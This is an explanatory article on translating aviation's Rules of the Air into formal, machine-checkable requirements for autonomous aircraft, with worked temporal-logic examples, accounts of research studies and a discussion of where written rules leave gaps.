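# Aviation rules as formal requirements for autonomous aircraft: finding and repairing gaps and contradictions

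## What aviation's written rules are, and what a formal requirement asks of them

The Rules of the Air are the written rules on how pilots must fly aircraft around one another and near the ground. They include which of two aircraft gives way, how far a pilot who relies on eyesight must stay from cloud, and what lights an aircraft shows at night. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil flying, sets them for the world in Annex 2 to its founding treaty, and states enact them in their own law. A larger body of writing supplements them, including manuals for air traffic controllers, minimum distances between aircraft, and procedures for crews, and nearly all of it was written for human readers.

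A formal requirement is a statement of what a system must do, written in a language with exact mathematical meaning so that a computer can check it. Engineers who build pilotless aircraft need such statements. The Rules of the Air are an obvious source, since experts wrote them and have corrected them for most of the history of powered flight. It is less clear whether rules that rely on human judgement can specify a machine's behaviour, and the answer differs from rule to rule.

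### The layers of rules

Aviation's highest-level rules are in a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. IFATCA's *UAS Flight Rules* (2024), a working paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers, quotes Article 12 of the convention. Under that article, each member state agrees to make aircraft over its territory follow the local rules and to keep those rules as close as possible to ICAO's. ICAO's rules apply directly over the high seas. The convention has nineteen annexes of Standards and Recommended Practices. A state may depart from a standard by filing a "difference", as the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2024) explains, so the rules can still differ between countries.

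The European Union enacts the Rules of the Air in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012), usually known as SERA (Standardised European Rules of the Air). According to EASA, the Union's aviation safety agency, the European Commission gave EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, a mandate in 2009 to help draft it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the general operating rules for aircraft, which are Part 91 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 91.113, *Right-of-way rules*, specifies which pilot must give way.

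All of these classify flights by how the pilot navigates and avoids other aircraft. Some general rules apply to everyone. Each flight also follows either the visual flight rules (VFR), which depend on the pilot seeing hazards, or the instrument flight rules (IFR), which allow flight in cloud but require more equipment and more predictable flying.

ICAO's main rulebook for controllers is its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services – Air Traffic Management*. Many of the rules controllers apply are separation minima, the least vertical, lateral or longitudinal spacing they must keep between two aircraft. Some regions, such as the North Atlantic, have their own minima. Crews follow their own procedures in the cockpit or at a remote control station. Under an earlier edition of the British guidance, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2015), operators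 of unmanned aircraft should have procedures for at least take-off and landing, en-route flight, loss of the control link and aborting after a critical failure.

Some sentences in these documents are not binding. In the Civil Aviation Authority's 2024 guidance, "must" marks a mandatory requirement, "should" marks a strong obligation that a person needs a clear justification for not meeting, and "may" marks a discretion. The guidance summarises law but is not itself law. Translating every "should" as "must" would produce requirements stricter than those that apply to pilots.

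The rules also vary widely in precision. Under the European Commission's regulation, a pilot on a visual flight at or above 3,050 metres (10,000 feet) needs 8 kilometres of visibility and must keep 1,500 metres horizontally and 300 metres vertically from cloud. A programmer could code these limits as written. Section 91.111 of the American rules, which comes just before the Code of Federal Regulations' *Right-of-way rules* (2012), forbids flying "so close to another aircraft as to create a collision hazard". It sets no minimum distance, and pilots are supposed to be able to judge without one.

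### How the rules change

ICAO's provisional predecessor began work on flight rules in 1945, and the first edition of Annex 2 took effect on 15 September 1948. It already had visual and instrument rules, but which set applied depended on the weather, as judged by the pilot in command. The 1952 edition separated out the general rules. In 1966 ICAO extended air traffic control to visual flights in some controlled airspace, and in 1990 it introduced the present airspace classes. According to IFATCA, as technology in the air and on the ground improved, the job of keeping aircraft apart moved from pilots watching by eye to controllers.

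The pace of revision has not slowed. The European regulation was amended eleven times between 2015 and 2024. The last amendment added a definition of an aircraft that takes off vertically but is neither an aeroplane nor a rotorcraft. Such changes matter to anyone with a formal version of the rules, because a new definition can alter the reach of every rule that uses the defined term. The American right-of-way section dates in its present form from 1989, and the FAA amended it in 2004, 2024 and 2025, according to the notes in the Code of Federal Regulations.

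After an accident, investigators can recommend rule changes, and the regulator decides what to do about them. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II*, a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), concerns an unmanned aircraft that in July 2019 entered controlled airspace at a holding point for Gatwick arrivals, drained its battery and fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses. The regulator had exempted the operator from part of the air navigation law on the basis of a safety case, but the investigators found that several statements in it were untrue. Some recommendations are adopted, and the April 2024 amendment to the British guidance includes notes that the AAIB had asked for.

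The airline pilots' federation, IFALPA, argues in a 2017 position paper, quoted by IFATCA, that the regulations for manned aviation rest on long experience and best practice, that they should change only to improve safety, and that unmanned aircraft should be built to follow them as they stand. But that experience comes from flying with a pilot on board, and a rule that has worked for seventy years may have worked partly because of things the pilot did that nobody wrote down.

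### Why they are proposed as requirements for unmanned aircraft

The proposal starts from what regulators ask for. *Certification of a Civil UAS*, by Cameron, Webster and colleagues, describes three demands in the British guidance of the time. A UAS is an unmanned aircraft system, meaning the aircraft, its control station and its links.

- Safety: the unmanned aircraft must be no less safe than a manned one.
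- Equivalence: it must be able to comply with the existing aviation rules.
- Transparency: it must not need special services in order to fly without adverse effects on others, and it must be able to work with air traffic control as it is.

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, gives much the same list, but takes equivalence to mean behaving like a manned aircraft. This is a stronger demand than compliance, because a good pilot does many things that no rule requires, and a machine could obey every rule and still behave unlike a pilot. A formal version of the Rules of the Air would be enough if equivalence meant only compliance, but engineers would have to write down more than the rules to make a machine behave like a pilot.

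The Civil Aviation Authority's 2015 guidance explains transparency in terms of the controller's work. Unless the parties have made special arrangements, the controller must not have to do anything different on the radio or telephone, apply different rules or work to different criteria. The aircraft must also follow instructions in a time comparable to that of a manned aircraft. The controller is still told that the aircraft is unmanned, because the guidance requires the word "UNMANNED" in the callsign on first contact.

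The 2024 edition still calls for at least the same safety and operational standards as for manned aircraft in the same type of operation and the same airspace. ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* says that integrating remotely piloted aircraft with other traffic should in no way increase the risk to manned aircraft. IFATCA's *Guidelines for ATCOs* (air traffic control officers) says they should comply with the rules for crewed aviation and appear equivalent to crewed aircraft from the perspective of controllers and other airspace users.

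A second reason concerns certification. A manufacturer of manned aircraft has to show that the machine is airworthy and may assume that a qualified crew will fly it. Without a crew, somebody has to certify the decisions too. The airworthiness codes are not much help with that because, as *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) describes them, they deal with equipment failures. For example, a catastrophic failure may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator can learn little from that kind of analysis about whether the software chose well when everything was working. The Rules of the Air are about choices, and they already exist, which helps because manufacturers want regulations before they build an aircraft and regulators want an aircraft to examine before they write regulations.

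In *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) therefore call such regulations an immediate source of specifications for a system that replaces a human operator. They warn, however, that replacing "pilot" with "autonomous system" throughout the Rules of the Air still leaves an imprecise document.

### Looking out of the window, and what replaces it

See-and-avoid, the pilot's duty to look for other aircraft and keep away from them, is the largest single thing to replace. SKYbrary's *See and Avoid* (2025) describes it as a method for use when the weather permits, and says it matters most where some of the traffic is not under a controller's instructions. The counterpart for an aircraft with no pilot looking out is detect and avoid, which ICAO defines as the ability to see or sense conflicting traffic or other hazards and "take the appropriate action". The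 Civil Aviation Authority wants it to deal with gliders, balloons, parachutists, terrain and bad weather as well as ordinary traffic, and to follow the Rules of the Air when avoiding them. The rules therefore have to define much of what counts as "appropriate".

TCAS is an older and narrower device, already used on manned aircraft. It instructs pilots to climb or descend when there is a risk of collision. (ACAS is the general name for such systems.) It relies on signals from transponders, the radio units with which aircraft answer radar, and needs no equipment on the ground. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position so that others with a receiver can detect it, but does not itself detect or avoid anything.

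Regulators call aircraft that signal their presence in these ways cooperative. In Britain, an unmanned aircraft that stays wholly inside controlled airspace where transponders are mandatory may rely on a cooperative system. If it might enter uncontrolled airspace, even in an emergency, it must normally be able to avoid aircraft that do not signal their presence.

### One rule written both ways

Formal requirements about behaviour over time usually go into temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always" (written □) and "eventually" (written ◇). A European rule for aircraft near an aerodrome makes a convenient example. In ordinary words: when approaching to land and after taking off, an aircraft other than a balloon must make all its turns to the left, unless something indicates otherwise or air traffic control instructs otherwise. In temporal logic, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬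 for "not" and → for "implies", it might come out like this:

□ ( nearAerodrome ∧ (approaching ∨ departed) ∧ turning ∧ ¬balloon ∧ ¬toldOtherwise → turningLeft )

At every moment, if all the conditions on the left of the arrow hold, the aircraft is turning left.

Translating the rule into a formula required decisions about its meaning. Without the condition "nearAerodrome", the formula would forbid a right turn in mid-ocean, since every aircraft there has taken off. In the regulation, that condition comes from the heading and the opening line. The regulation also doesn't define where "near" ends. Under its definition of aerodrome traffic, aircraft in the vicinity of an aerodrome include, but are not limited to, those entering or leaving the traffic circuit. A pilot can work with that open-ended definition, but a computer needs a boundary, and whoever picks one adds something to the law.

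An aircraft that never turns at all satisfies the formula as well. Computer scientists call a requirement of this type a safety property: nothing bad ever happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that an aircraft which receives an instruction eventually complies:

□ ( instructed → ◇ complied )

The word "eventually" is too weak here, because complying an hour later would still satisfy the requirement. Sogokon and colleagues describe extensions of temporal logic that attach time limits to the operators, so that one can write "within ten seconds" instead. Someone still has to determine the limit, because "a timescale comparable with that of a manned aircraft" doesn't give a number.

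Engineers have two main tools for working with requirements in this form. A model checker is software that explores every reachable state of a model to see whether a property always holds. If some run of the model breaks the left-turn rule, the checker flags the error. It needs little human help, but the model leaves out most of the real aircraft and the real sky. A theorem prover is software that checks a mathematical proof step by step, usually with a person guiding it. This takes more work, but a single proof can cover every speed and heading. Sogokon and colleagues report that Rizaldi and others used a prover called Isabelle for German rules on overtaking by road. Rizaldi's group, too, had to define a legal word, "endangered", exactly before they could prove anything.

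Both tools do what Patchett and colleagues call verification, which means checking that a system meets its specified requirements. Validation means checking that the system does what is actually needed. If a rule has been badly translated into a formal requirement, an aircraft can pass verification, but even a perfect proof that it obeys the translated rule is of no use.

### Consistency, completeness and accuracy

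A set of formal rules can itself be faulty, and it can be faulty in three separate ways. Imagine that the managers of a drone corridor write two rules for any two aircraft that meet there:

1. The heavier aircraft gives way to the lighter.
2. The faster aircraft gives way to the slower.

Rules are consistent if there is no situation in which they give incompatible answers. Suppose a heavy, slow cargo drone meets a light, fast courier drone. Under rule 1 the cargo drone gives way, and under rule 2 the courier does. This is a logical contradiction only if we also state that one aircraft gives way and the other continues. Without that statement, a computer will accept that both give way, even though they could then turn into each other. Much of the work of finding contradictions is writing down background facts that everybody in aviation takes for granted.

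A set of rules is complete if it specifies what to do in every situation it is meant to cover. This pair is incomplete because it doesn't specify what to do when two identical drones have the same speed. The rules also don't address battery charging, but that isn't a gap because they aren't meant to cover it.

Accuracy means that the formal rules give the answer that competent practitioners would give. Suppose an ambulance helicopter with a failing engine meets a small survey drone. The helicopter is heavier and faster, so both rules make it give way. There is no contradiction and no gap, and any pilot or controller would call the answer wrong. (In the actual American rules an aircraft in distress has the right-of-way over all other traffic.)

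The managers can remove the contradiction by letting rule 2 apply only between aircraft of equal weight, and fill the gap by adding a tie-breaker for aircraft that match in both respects. The rules are then consistent and complete, but they are still inaccurate, because they make the helicopter give way to the drone. Given the background facts, a computer can find contradictions and gaps without other information about flying. To check accuracy, somebody has to ask pilots and controllers, or look at what they did.

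Human crews cope with the first two faults by using their judgment. Certified software has less room to do so. The Civil Aviation Authority requires the systems of unmanned aircraft to be deterministic, meaning they must always respond in the same way to the same data. Where the rules conflict or don't cover a situation, the software will still do something, and a designer will have decided what that is, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

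Rules that cover every possible input and never contradict each other can still be unsafe. The single rule "hold your course whatever happens" meets both conditions, but two aircraft on a collision course would crash if they followed it. A set of rules is sufficient for safety only if aircraft that obey it cannot collide, and that depends on facts outside the rules: how fast the aircraft fly, how tightly they turn, how soon each detects the other, and whether the other one obeys. The repaired corridor rules always specify which aircraft gives way, but not when it must start to turn or how far, so two drones that obey them could still collide.

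Researchers working on self-driving cars have met a version of this problem. Sogokon and colleagues note the criticism that a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye aims at a car that cannot be blamed for an accident, which is different from a car that avoids accidents. They also report other researchers' view that any specification for a vehicle should state its assumptions about the environment, as one half of a contract. Aviation regulators plan for the assumptions to fail. In British controlled airspace, controllers separate an unmanned aircraft on an instrument flight from other traffic, but the aircraft still needs a collision-avoidance capability in case that separation breaks down.

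## Choosing the rules and writing down what they leave to the pilot

Anyone translating the Rules of the Air into formal requirements first has to choose which rules to translate. The 2007 British edition ran to about 15,000 words plus illustrations, and Sogokon and colleagues consider it impractical to formalise all of it. Webster, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that the rules are imprecise, so a formula that captured everything a rule means could be very large. Some rules also depend on what a pilot knows or expects, or on what another pilot intends.

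### Which rules to take

Webster and colleagues chose three rules for that study. Two aircraft that approach head-on with a danger of collision must each turn right. An aircraft near an aerodrome must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise. No aircraft may taxi without permission.

They wanted clear rules that would come up on a simple flight, from taxiing out to landing, including one case in which the aircraft has to avoid something and one in which it has to ask a human before acting. They also looked for rules that might conflict, such as the head-on rule and the aerodrome rule, which conflict when two aircraft meet nose to nose near a runway. They left out rules with specific heights or distances because their model of the aircraft didn't include them.

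The numerical rules were left out because the model contained only messages, such as a sensor's report that something was approaching, and no positions. These rules look like the easiest to program, but how easy a rule is to formalise depends partly on the model that engineers plan to check it against.

Other groups have chosen different rules to formalize. *Interpretation and Formalization of the Right-of-Way Rules*, by Carreño, Moscato and colleagues, mathematically defines a single section of the American regulations, 91.113. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming*, by Varanasi, Meng and colleagues (2022), covers all ten general rules of a much shorter document, the Academy of Model Aeronautics safety code, which American hobby flyers follow. That code was simple enough to turn into a list of yes-or-no questions.

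The choice of rules limits what researchers can conclude. Webster's group inferred from its three rules that formal methods can establish compliance with at least some of the Rules of the Air, which is fair. It added that quite a number of the others are similarly straightforward, which may be true, but three rules picked for their clarity are no evidence of it. A subset of the rules can also be free of contradictions even when the full document contains them.

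The researchers had to simplify even clear rules. Under the aerodrome rule, a pilot may have to turn right because of the pattern of the other traffic, a signal on the ground, or an instruction from a controller. The researchers combined these into one condition, "toldOtherwise". A pilotless aircraft would need a radio for the controller, a camera for the ground signal, and some way of working out the traffic pattern from the movements of other aircraft. The formula works only if some other part of the aircraft has already done all this.

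Their formula for the aerodrome rule also forbids the right turn only if no object is approaching, a condition that the quoted rule lacks. The condition is sensible, since without it the aircraft could not obey both rules in a head-on meeting near a runway. But the researchers added it themselves, and a reader who saw only the formula would think it was part of the law.

### Words that have no measure

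Section 107.37 (eCFR, *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*) is the American right-of-way rule for small unmanned aircraft. Its first paragraph bars a small drone from passing over, under or ahead of another aircraft unless it is "well clear", but gives no distance. Its second paragraph repeats the ban in section 91.111 on flying "so close" to another aircraft as to create a "collision hazard", again without a distance. The FAA wrote this section for drones, so the vagueness is not just left over from when every aircraft had a pilot on board to judge distance by eye.

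Someone formalising a rule can replace a vague term with something measurable. One rule forbids flying in a "careless or reckless manner", and the program by Varanasi and colleagues counts a flyer as careless or reckless if the flyer has a history of violations. A computer can check this easily, but the definition misses recklessness by anyone without a past violation and counts a careful flyer with an old violation as reckless on every flight.

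Another option is to drop the difficult words. The same safety code asks flyers to give way to aircraft carrying people and to use a spotter (a helper who watches the sky) "when appropriate". The program omits "when appropriate", which makes its rule stricter than the original. A flyer who gives way but reasonably does without a spotter would fail the check.

The program can also leave the judgement to a person. The code forbids flying under the influence of any drug that could affect the flyer's ability to control the model, and the program asks the flyer whether this applies. This works for a questionnaire that a person fills in before a flight, but not for an aircraft that has to answer the question itself.

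Webster and colleagues found a more complicated case in a later, larger study based on the British rules. An aircraft that can't talk to its destination by radio must not set off if the destination is in a control zone and the forecasts indicate poor visibility or low cloud there. The rule covers only forecasts that it is "reasonably practicable" for the commander to obtain. Their formula omits that phrase, so it doesn't specify how hard the aircraft must try to get a forecast. The formula also requires the aircraft to stay at the ramp forever once the conditions hold, even if the weather clears an hour later, which no human reader would take the rule to mean.

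Some vague wording in the rules is useful because one phrase can cover many cases, as long as a competent person applies it. For example, how close two aircraft can fly without creating a collision hazard depends on their speed, their size, the visibility and how well each can turn. A single minimum distance would be too strict for two slow drones over a field and too lax for two fast ones in poor light. Engineers can instead calculate a distance from the speeds and conditions, but then they have to justify the calculation.

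### A number borrowed from another rule

Webster and colleagues also wanted to check a requirement about distance, but the rule on keeping away from other aircraft gives no figure and only forbids flying so near as to create a danger of collision. They therefore took a number from the same document's rule on low flying, which forbids an aircraft to come "closer than 500 feet to any person, vessel, vehicle or structure" without the regulator's written permission. They assumed that a safe distance between aircraft would also be at least 500 feet, and applied the limit throughout the flight.

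Webster and colleagues say openly that they did this. The model checker needed a number, and they at least took one from aviation law, but from a rule with a different purpose. That rule's list does not include aircraft, and everything on it is stationary or slow by comparison. Two light aircraft flying towards each other at 100 knots each close at about 340 feet per second, so they cover 500 feet in about a second and a half. Pilots who first noticed each other at that distance would probably have no time to react. Aircraft flying in formation by agreement, however, are often much closer than 500 feet without breaking any rule.

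The formula states that the distance is never unsafe, where "unsafe" means less than 500 feet. The agent (the program that makes the aircraft's decisions) passed this test in a simulated head-on encounter, so the aircraft stayed at least 500 feet away. The law requires the aircraft to avoid a danger of collision, and the test shows that it did so only if the borrowed 500-foot figure is an adequate threshold for that danger.

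Another version of the 500-foot property suspends the requirement during takeoff and landing, an exception that the quoted sentence doesn't contain. Some such exception is unavoidable, since an aircraft can't land without coming near the ground and the things on it. But anyone who compares the formula with the sentence will need to know whether the difference was deliberate.

### Duties nobody wrote down

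The gaps described so far can be traced to a word or a missing number in the text, but some of a pilot's duties are not written down at all. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a wing that comes off in flight. No rule requires the operator to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because a human pilot would notice if one were lost. Software might detect that the aircraft had become unstable and still choose manoeuvres that only work with two wings, unless its designers had anticipated this case.

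They list other things that examiners never test because everyone has them. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. A pilot can tell that a sound is bad without having heard it before, or feel a vibration that no simulator reproduces. Regulators also assume that pilots want to survive, and so will not crash on purpose.

Some unwritten duties concern the purpose of the activity. A human air traffic controller knows without being told that flights are supposed to take place. But if engineers only require an automated system to keep aircraft from coming into conflict, it could meet that requirement perfectly by keeping every aircraft on the ground, as Fisher and colleagues observe. The engineers also have to specify how much traffic the system must handle and how long an aircraft may wait.

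Webster's group also believes that many rules of the form "in situation A, do B" implicitly mean "in situation A, do B, unless B is likely to lead to some serious problem". Their example is the head-on rule, under which two aircraft approaching each other both turn right. If the other aircraft's left wing drops, suggesting that it is about to turn left, a right turn would take both aircraft to the same side, and a sensible pilot would turn left instead.

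Webster and colleagues added this to their agent, and they had to change the formal requirement as well, because an aircraft that behaved sensibly would have failed the old one. In the new version the aircraft turns left if it has detected that the other intends to turn left, and turns right if the other intends to turn right or its intention is unknown. This handles one exception to one rule. It also creates a new thing to define, since the sensors now have to recognise an intention. (The law gives pilots some power to deviate from the rules in an emergency, but a power to deviate doesn't tell a machine when to use it.)

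### What the experts added

Pilots call this unwritten competence airmanship. To write some of it down, Webster and colleagues derived 15 requirements from interviews with subject-matter experts. They checked the agent against these and eight properties based on the Rules of the Air, for a total of 23. They describe the 15 as a representative sample that was not intended to be exhaustive.

About half of the new requirements are duties to pay attention to air traffic control, other aircraft, weather and closures, fuel, position, the planned route, and the condition of the aircraft. Others require a fuel check before each of three phases of flight, or a new route when an information service reports that airspace has closed. One requires the commander to stop trying to complete the mission once it is complete. The researchers say this is almost too obvious to tell a human, but a program may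 well continue without an instruction to stop.

The formulas use temporal logic with a few extra symbols. B(p) means that the agent holds p to be true, for instance because a sensor has reported it, and A(p) means that the agent does p. With the names shortened, the property for the head-on rule is:

□ ( B(intruderAircraft) → ◇ B(emergencyAvoid) )

The formula requires that whenever the agent believes an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has switched to its emergency avoidance mode. The formula omits the right turn, which is the part of the rule a pilot would think of first. The researchers consider it adequate because, in their design, switching to that mode makes a separate route planner calculate a path to the right. The right turn therefore depends on an assumption about the planner.

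They also use the same formula for the commander's duty to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision and for the ban on flying dangerously close to other aircraft. They justify it for the collision duty by saying that the agent, as designed, could do nothing else. This is a weak reading of the duty, because if "all possible measures" means whatever the aircraft can do, a designer can satisfy it by building an aircraft that can do very little.

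The duty to pay attention to air traffic control becomes:

□ ◇ B(polled(atc))

Under the formula, the agent keeps polling the radio subsystem for new messages forever. "Always eventually" is the standard way to express this endless repetition. But an agent that collected every instruction and ignored them all would satisfy the formula. When an instructor tells a student pilot to pay attention to the controller, both understand that the student should also act on what the controller says.

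The fuel check before taxiing has the same weakness:

□ ( A(startTaxi) → B(fuelLevel) )

The agent always has a figure for the current fuel level when it orders the aircraft to start taxiing, but that figure could be zero. None of the 23 properties requires enough fuel for the route, even though that is the only reason a pilot checks the level. The experts probably didn't mention this requirement because it was too obvious. The written rules omit things for the same reason, and interviewing experts reveals some of them but not all.

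The listed requirement closest to covering a missing wing is that the commander must regularly check that the aircraft is in good working order. In the formal version, the agent must keep polling the subsystem that reports on the vehicle's health. If that subsystem has no sensor for a missing wing, the aircraft can lose one and still meet the requirement.

Another of the 15 is that the commander should keep trying to complete the mission until it is complete. The researchers note that their version is strict, because the agent may not drop the goal even after concluding that it can't be achieved. They accept that letting the agent give up may be better.

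### A checklist written for a different height

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both of the Airbus A320's engines lost nearly all their thrust at about 2,800 feet, and the crew had to abandon their mission. They had roughly three and a half minutes before the aircraft came down.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reports in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds and Subsequent Ditching on the Hudson River* (2010) that the most suitable procedure in the crew's cockpit handbook was the checklist for a failure of both engines. But Airbus had designed that checklist for a failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew has enough height and time to keep trying to restart the engines. The steps for landing on water came late in the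 checklist.

The first officer began the checklist and worked on restarting the engines, but he never reached the ditching steps. Before calling for the checklist, the captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that can supply electricity. The NTSB found that starting it improved the outcome, because it kept the flight computers in the mode that protects the aircraft against a stall. The captain judged that he could not safely reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

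A system that had to follow the checklist as written would have started the procedure, because the stated condition, that both engines had failed, was true. The designers had also assumed that there would be enough height to finish the procedure, but they didn't write that condition down. The system would have had no reason to start the auxiliary power unit out of order or to abandon the restart attempts, and it would have run out of height before it reached the ditching instructions. It would also have needed some other basis for choosing the river over a runway, because the restart steps don't cover where to land.

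This was a crew procedure, not one of the Rules of the Air, but it had the same kind of fault as the head-on rule with its unstated "unless". The instructions were reasonable in the situation they were written for, and the crew had to recognise that their own situation was different.

### Whether the list can ever be finished

There is a good case that people can fill such gaps by looking for them. After the accident, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. A missing condition is fairly easy to write down once somebody has identified it, as with adding "and the fuel is enough for the route" to the fuel requirement.

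There are other sources besides interviews. Fisher and colleagues propose starting with what a human must show to get a licence and working out how to test the same thing in software. A written exam is unsuitable, because software could memorise the answers without being able to apply them. The next step is to list the abilities that a licence holder is assumed to have but nobody tests, followed by the relevant laws and the situations in which breaking them would be justified. Finally, they look at the controls, since a cockpit built for people may depend on human hands, reaction times and common sense. The missing-wing example comes from this last step, and pilots might never have mentioned it if an interviewer had asked them to describe their duties.

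The opposing argument is that judgement is largely the ability to deal with situations nobody has listed. Fisher and colleagues observe that current approaches to certification often assume a finite set of hazards that people can identify in advance and that will not change during the system's life. They doubt that this holds in complex environments, especially if the system learns as it operates. They mention a flight on which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. Software with a correct response to each alert might have tried to carry out all of them.

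Similarly, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* that driving instructors spend much of their time on special cases, and that much of the driving test checks whether learners interpret the rules in the same way. If so, part of what a licence certifies is not in the written rules. The same researchers also ask what a drone should do in conditions beyond its training, such as gusty winds between buildings. Sogokon and colleagues say that some official requirements refer directly to what a pilot of a certain skill could do, and that these requirements can't currently be formalised.

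Although elicitation can reveal gaps in a list, the second view is right that no number of interviews can show that the list is complete. The missing low-altitude checklist was a gap that could be filled, but the NTSB asked for one only after an accident. Experts also have trouble describing things they do without noticing.

Elicitation is still useful, because the size of the problem depends on what the aircraft is for. Fisher and colleagues note that an autopilot that operates only in cruise doesn't need the requirements for landing. A survey drone that stays below a low ceiling over empty farmland faces fewer unlisted situations than an airliner over New York. Engineers can narrow the operation until the list is plausibly good enough, and keep a person available to handle situations it doesn't cover.

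Fisher and colleagues also want to give the system a layer of general principles for situations where the rules don't fit. This would help with cases nobody foresaw. But a principle such as "avoid serious harm" has the same defect as "collision hazard", because somebody must still decide what counts as serious and how likely the harm has to be.

### Recording each assumption

Some assumptions will be wrong, so engineers need to be able to find them later. The record below uses the 500-foot requirement as an example and is short enough to fill in for every formula.

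1. Copy the exact words of the rule, with its paragraph number and the date of the edition. Here that means two rules, the one on proximity to other aircraft and the one on low flying.
2. Mark everything in the rule that is missing from the formula, and everything in the formula that is missing from the rule. "Danger of collision" has gone, and "500 feet" has come in.
3. Write the assumption as a sentence that could turn out to be false: "Two aircraft that stay at least 500 feet apart are in no danger of collision."
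4. Note where it came from: the law, an expert, the design of the aircraft, or the engineer's own choice. In this case the researchers chose it themselves and took the number from a rule about something else.
5. List what has to work for the assumption to hold, and describe a case in which it would fail. The sensor must detect the other aircraft early enough to keep the distance. Two fast aircraft that pass 500 feet apart on converging courses may still be in danger if one of them turns.
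6. Name someone who is competent to accept or reject the assumption, and the changes that should make them look at it again, such as a faster aircraft or an amended rule. If nobody will accept it, leave the entry open and do not count the requirement as finished.

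## Choosing a formal language and a way of translating into it

Once engineers have chosen a rule and recorded their assumptions about it, they need a formal language to write it in. Every such language leaves something out, and those that a computer can check easily usually leave out more.

| Language | What it expresses well | What it expresses badly | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic | Order and duration, such as "until" or "within ten seconds" | Geometry, arithmetic, exceptions that arrive later | Automatic, on a simplified model |
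| Higher-order logic, which can make statements about functions such as flight paths | Nearly all of mathematics, including distance and motion | Little, though the definitions can be long | A program checks the proof, but a person usually has to find it |
| Decision table, with a row for each combination of conditions | Choices that depend on a few yes-or-no conditions at one moment | Order, duration and long lists of conditions (ten conditions need up to 1,024 rows) | Automatic |
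| Logic program with exceptions | Defaults that hold unless something overrides them | Time, unless the programmer adds it | Automatic, for a given set of facts |

### One rule in two languages

The rule that no aircraft may taxi at an aerodrome without permission is short enough to write out twice. In temporal logic it is:

□ ( taxiing → permitted )

Answer set programming is a type of logic programming in which a rule can depend on the absence of a proof. In it, the same rule becomes:

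violation :- taxiing, not permitted.

The symbol ":-" means "if", and "not" means that the program can't prove what follows. A violation occurs if the aircraft is taxiing and the program can't prove that it has permission.

The second version does not represent time. Suppose an aircraft starts to taxi at 10:00 and gets permission at 10:02. A program that receives both facts together finds no violation, whereas the temporal formula is false because the aircraft had no permission at 10:00. A programmer can attach a time to every fact, and Varanasi and colleagues mention related languages that model change and translate easily into answer set programs. Their own program for hobby flyers does not model time, because the flyer answers all the questions at one sitting.

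The first version omits the default. It needs "permitted" to be either true or false at every moment, so if a radio message arrives garbled, some other part of the aircraft has to set its value. It is also awkward to extend. Suppose the aerodrome later excuses aircraft that are escaping a fire. In answer set programming, the engineer adds "not excused" to the rule once, then writes each exception as a separate line, such as "excused :- escapingFire". In temporal logic, "excused" could be true at any time unless the engineer defines it with a full list of excuses, and the engineer has to rewrite that list whenever it grows.

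Much of the model-aircraft code consists of defaults and exceptions. For example, a flyer may not fly a model heavier than 55 pounds unless a special programme has certified it:

violation_7 :- aircraft_weighs_above_55_pounds, not certified_by_ama_large_program.

When the program by Varanasi and colleagues finds a violation, it prints its reasoning as a tree of English sentences. It also works out the smallest change to the flyer's answers that would remove the violation. It does this by searching combinations of yes and no answers for ones without a violation and picking the one closest to what the flyer said.

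Treating a missing proof as a "no" is cautious for permissions, since the aircraft stays where it is until permission is proved. It is risky for hazards, because any hazard that has not been proved is treated as absent. For example, the rule on alcohol and drugs becomes "violation_3 :- alcohol_drug_influence", and the program stores only "yes" answers. If nobody answers the question, the program treats the flyer as sober. In the same way, an aircraft with a broken sensor would treat the runway as clear. Engineers can instead require proof that there is no hazard, but they have to check for each rule whether the default is cautious.

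Circular rules can also cause problems. If each of two aircraft must give way unless the other does, an answer set solver returns two solutions, one in which the first aircraft gives way and one in which the second does. Both satisfy the rules, so someone still has to choose between them.

### How expressive the language should be

Temporal logics differ in what they can express. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the most common, describes one run of the system at a time, so, as Sogokon and colleagues point out, it can't express that something always remains possible. Fuel planning, for example, requires that at every point in the flight there is some way of continuing that reaches an aerodrome. Computation tree logic (CTL), which describes branching futures, can express this as AG EF atAerodrome. But CTL can't express that the aircraft eventually reaches an aerodrome and stays there, which is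 easy to express in LTL.

Signal temporal logic deals with continuous quantities and measures how close a run comes to breaking a rule. An aircraft that passes another at 510 feet and one that passes at 2,000 feet both satisfy a 500-foot minimum, the first by 10 feet and the second by 1,500. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours measuring compliance by degree when training self-driving cars, because a yes-or-no result can't reflect reasonable deviations. The law usually requires only compliance, though. The method in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) therefore leaves vehicles free to pursue their own aims once they meet the legal requirements.

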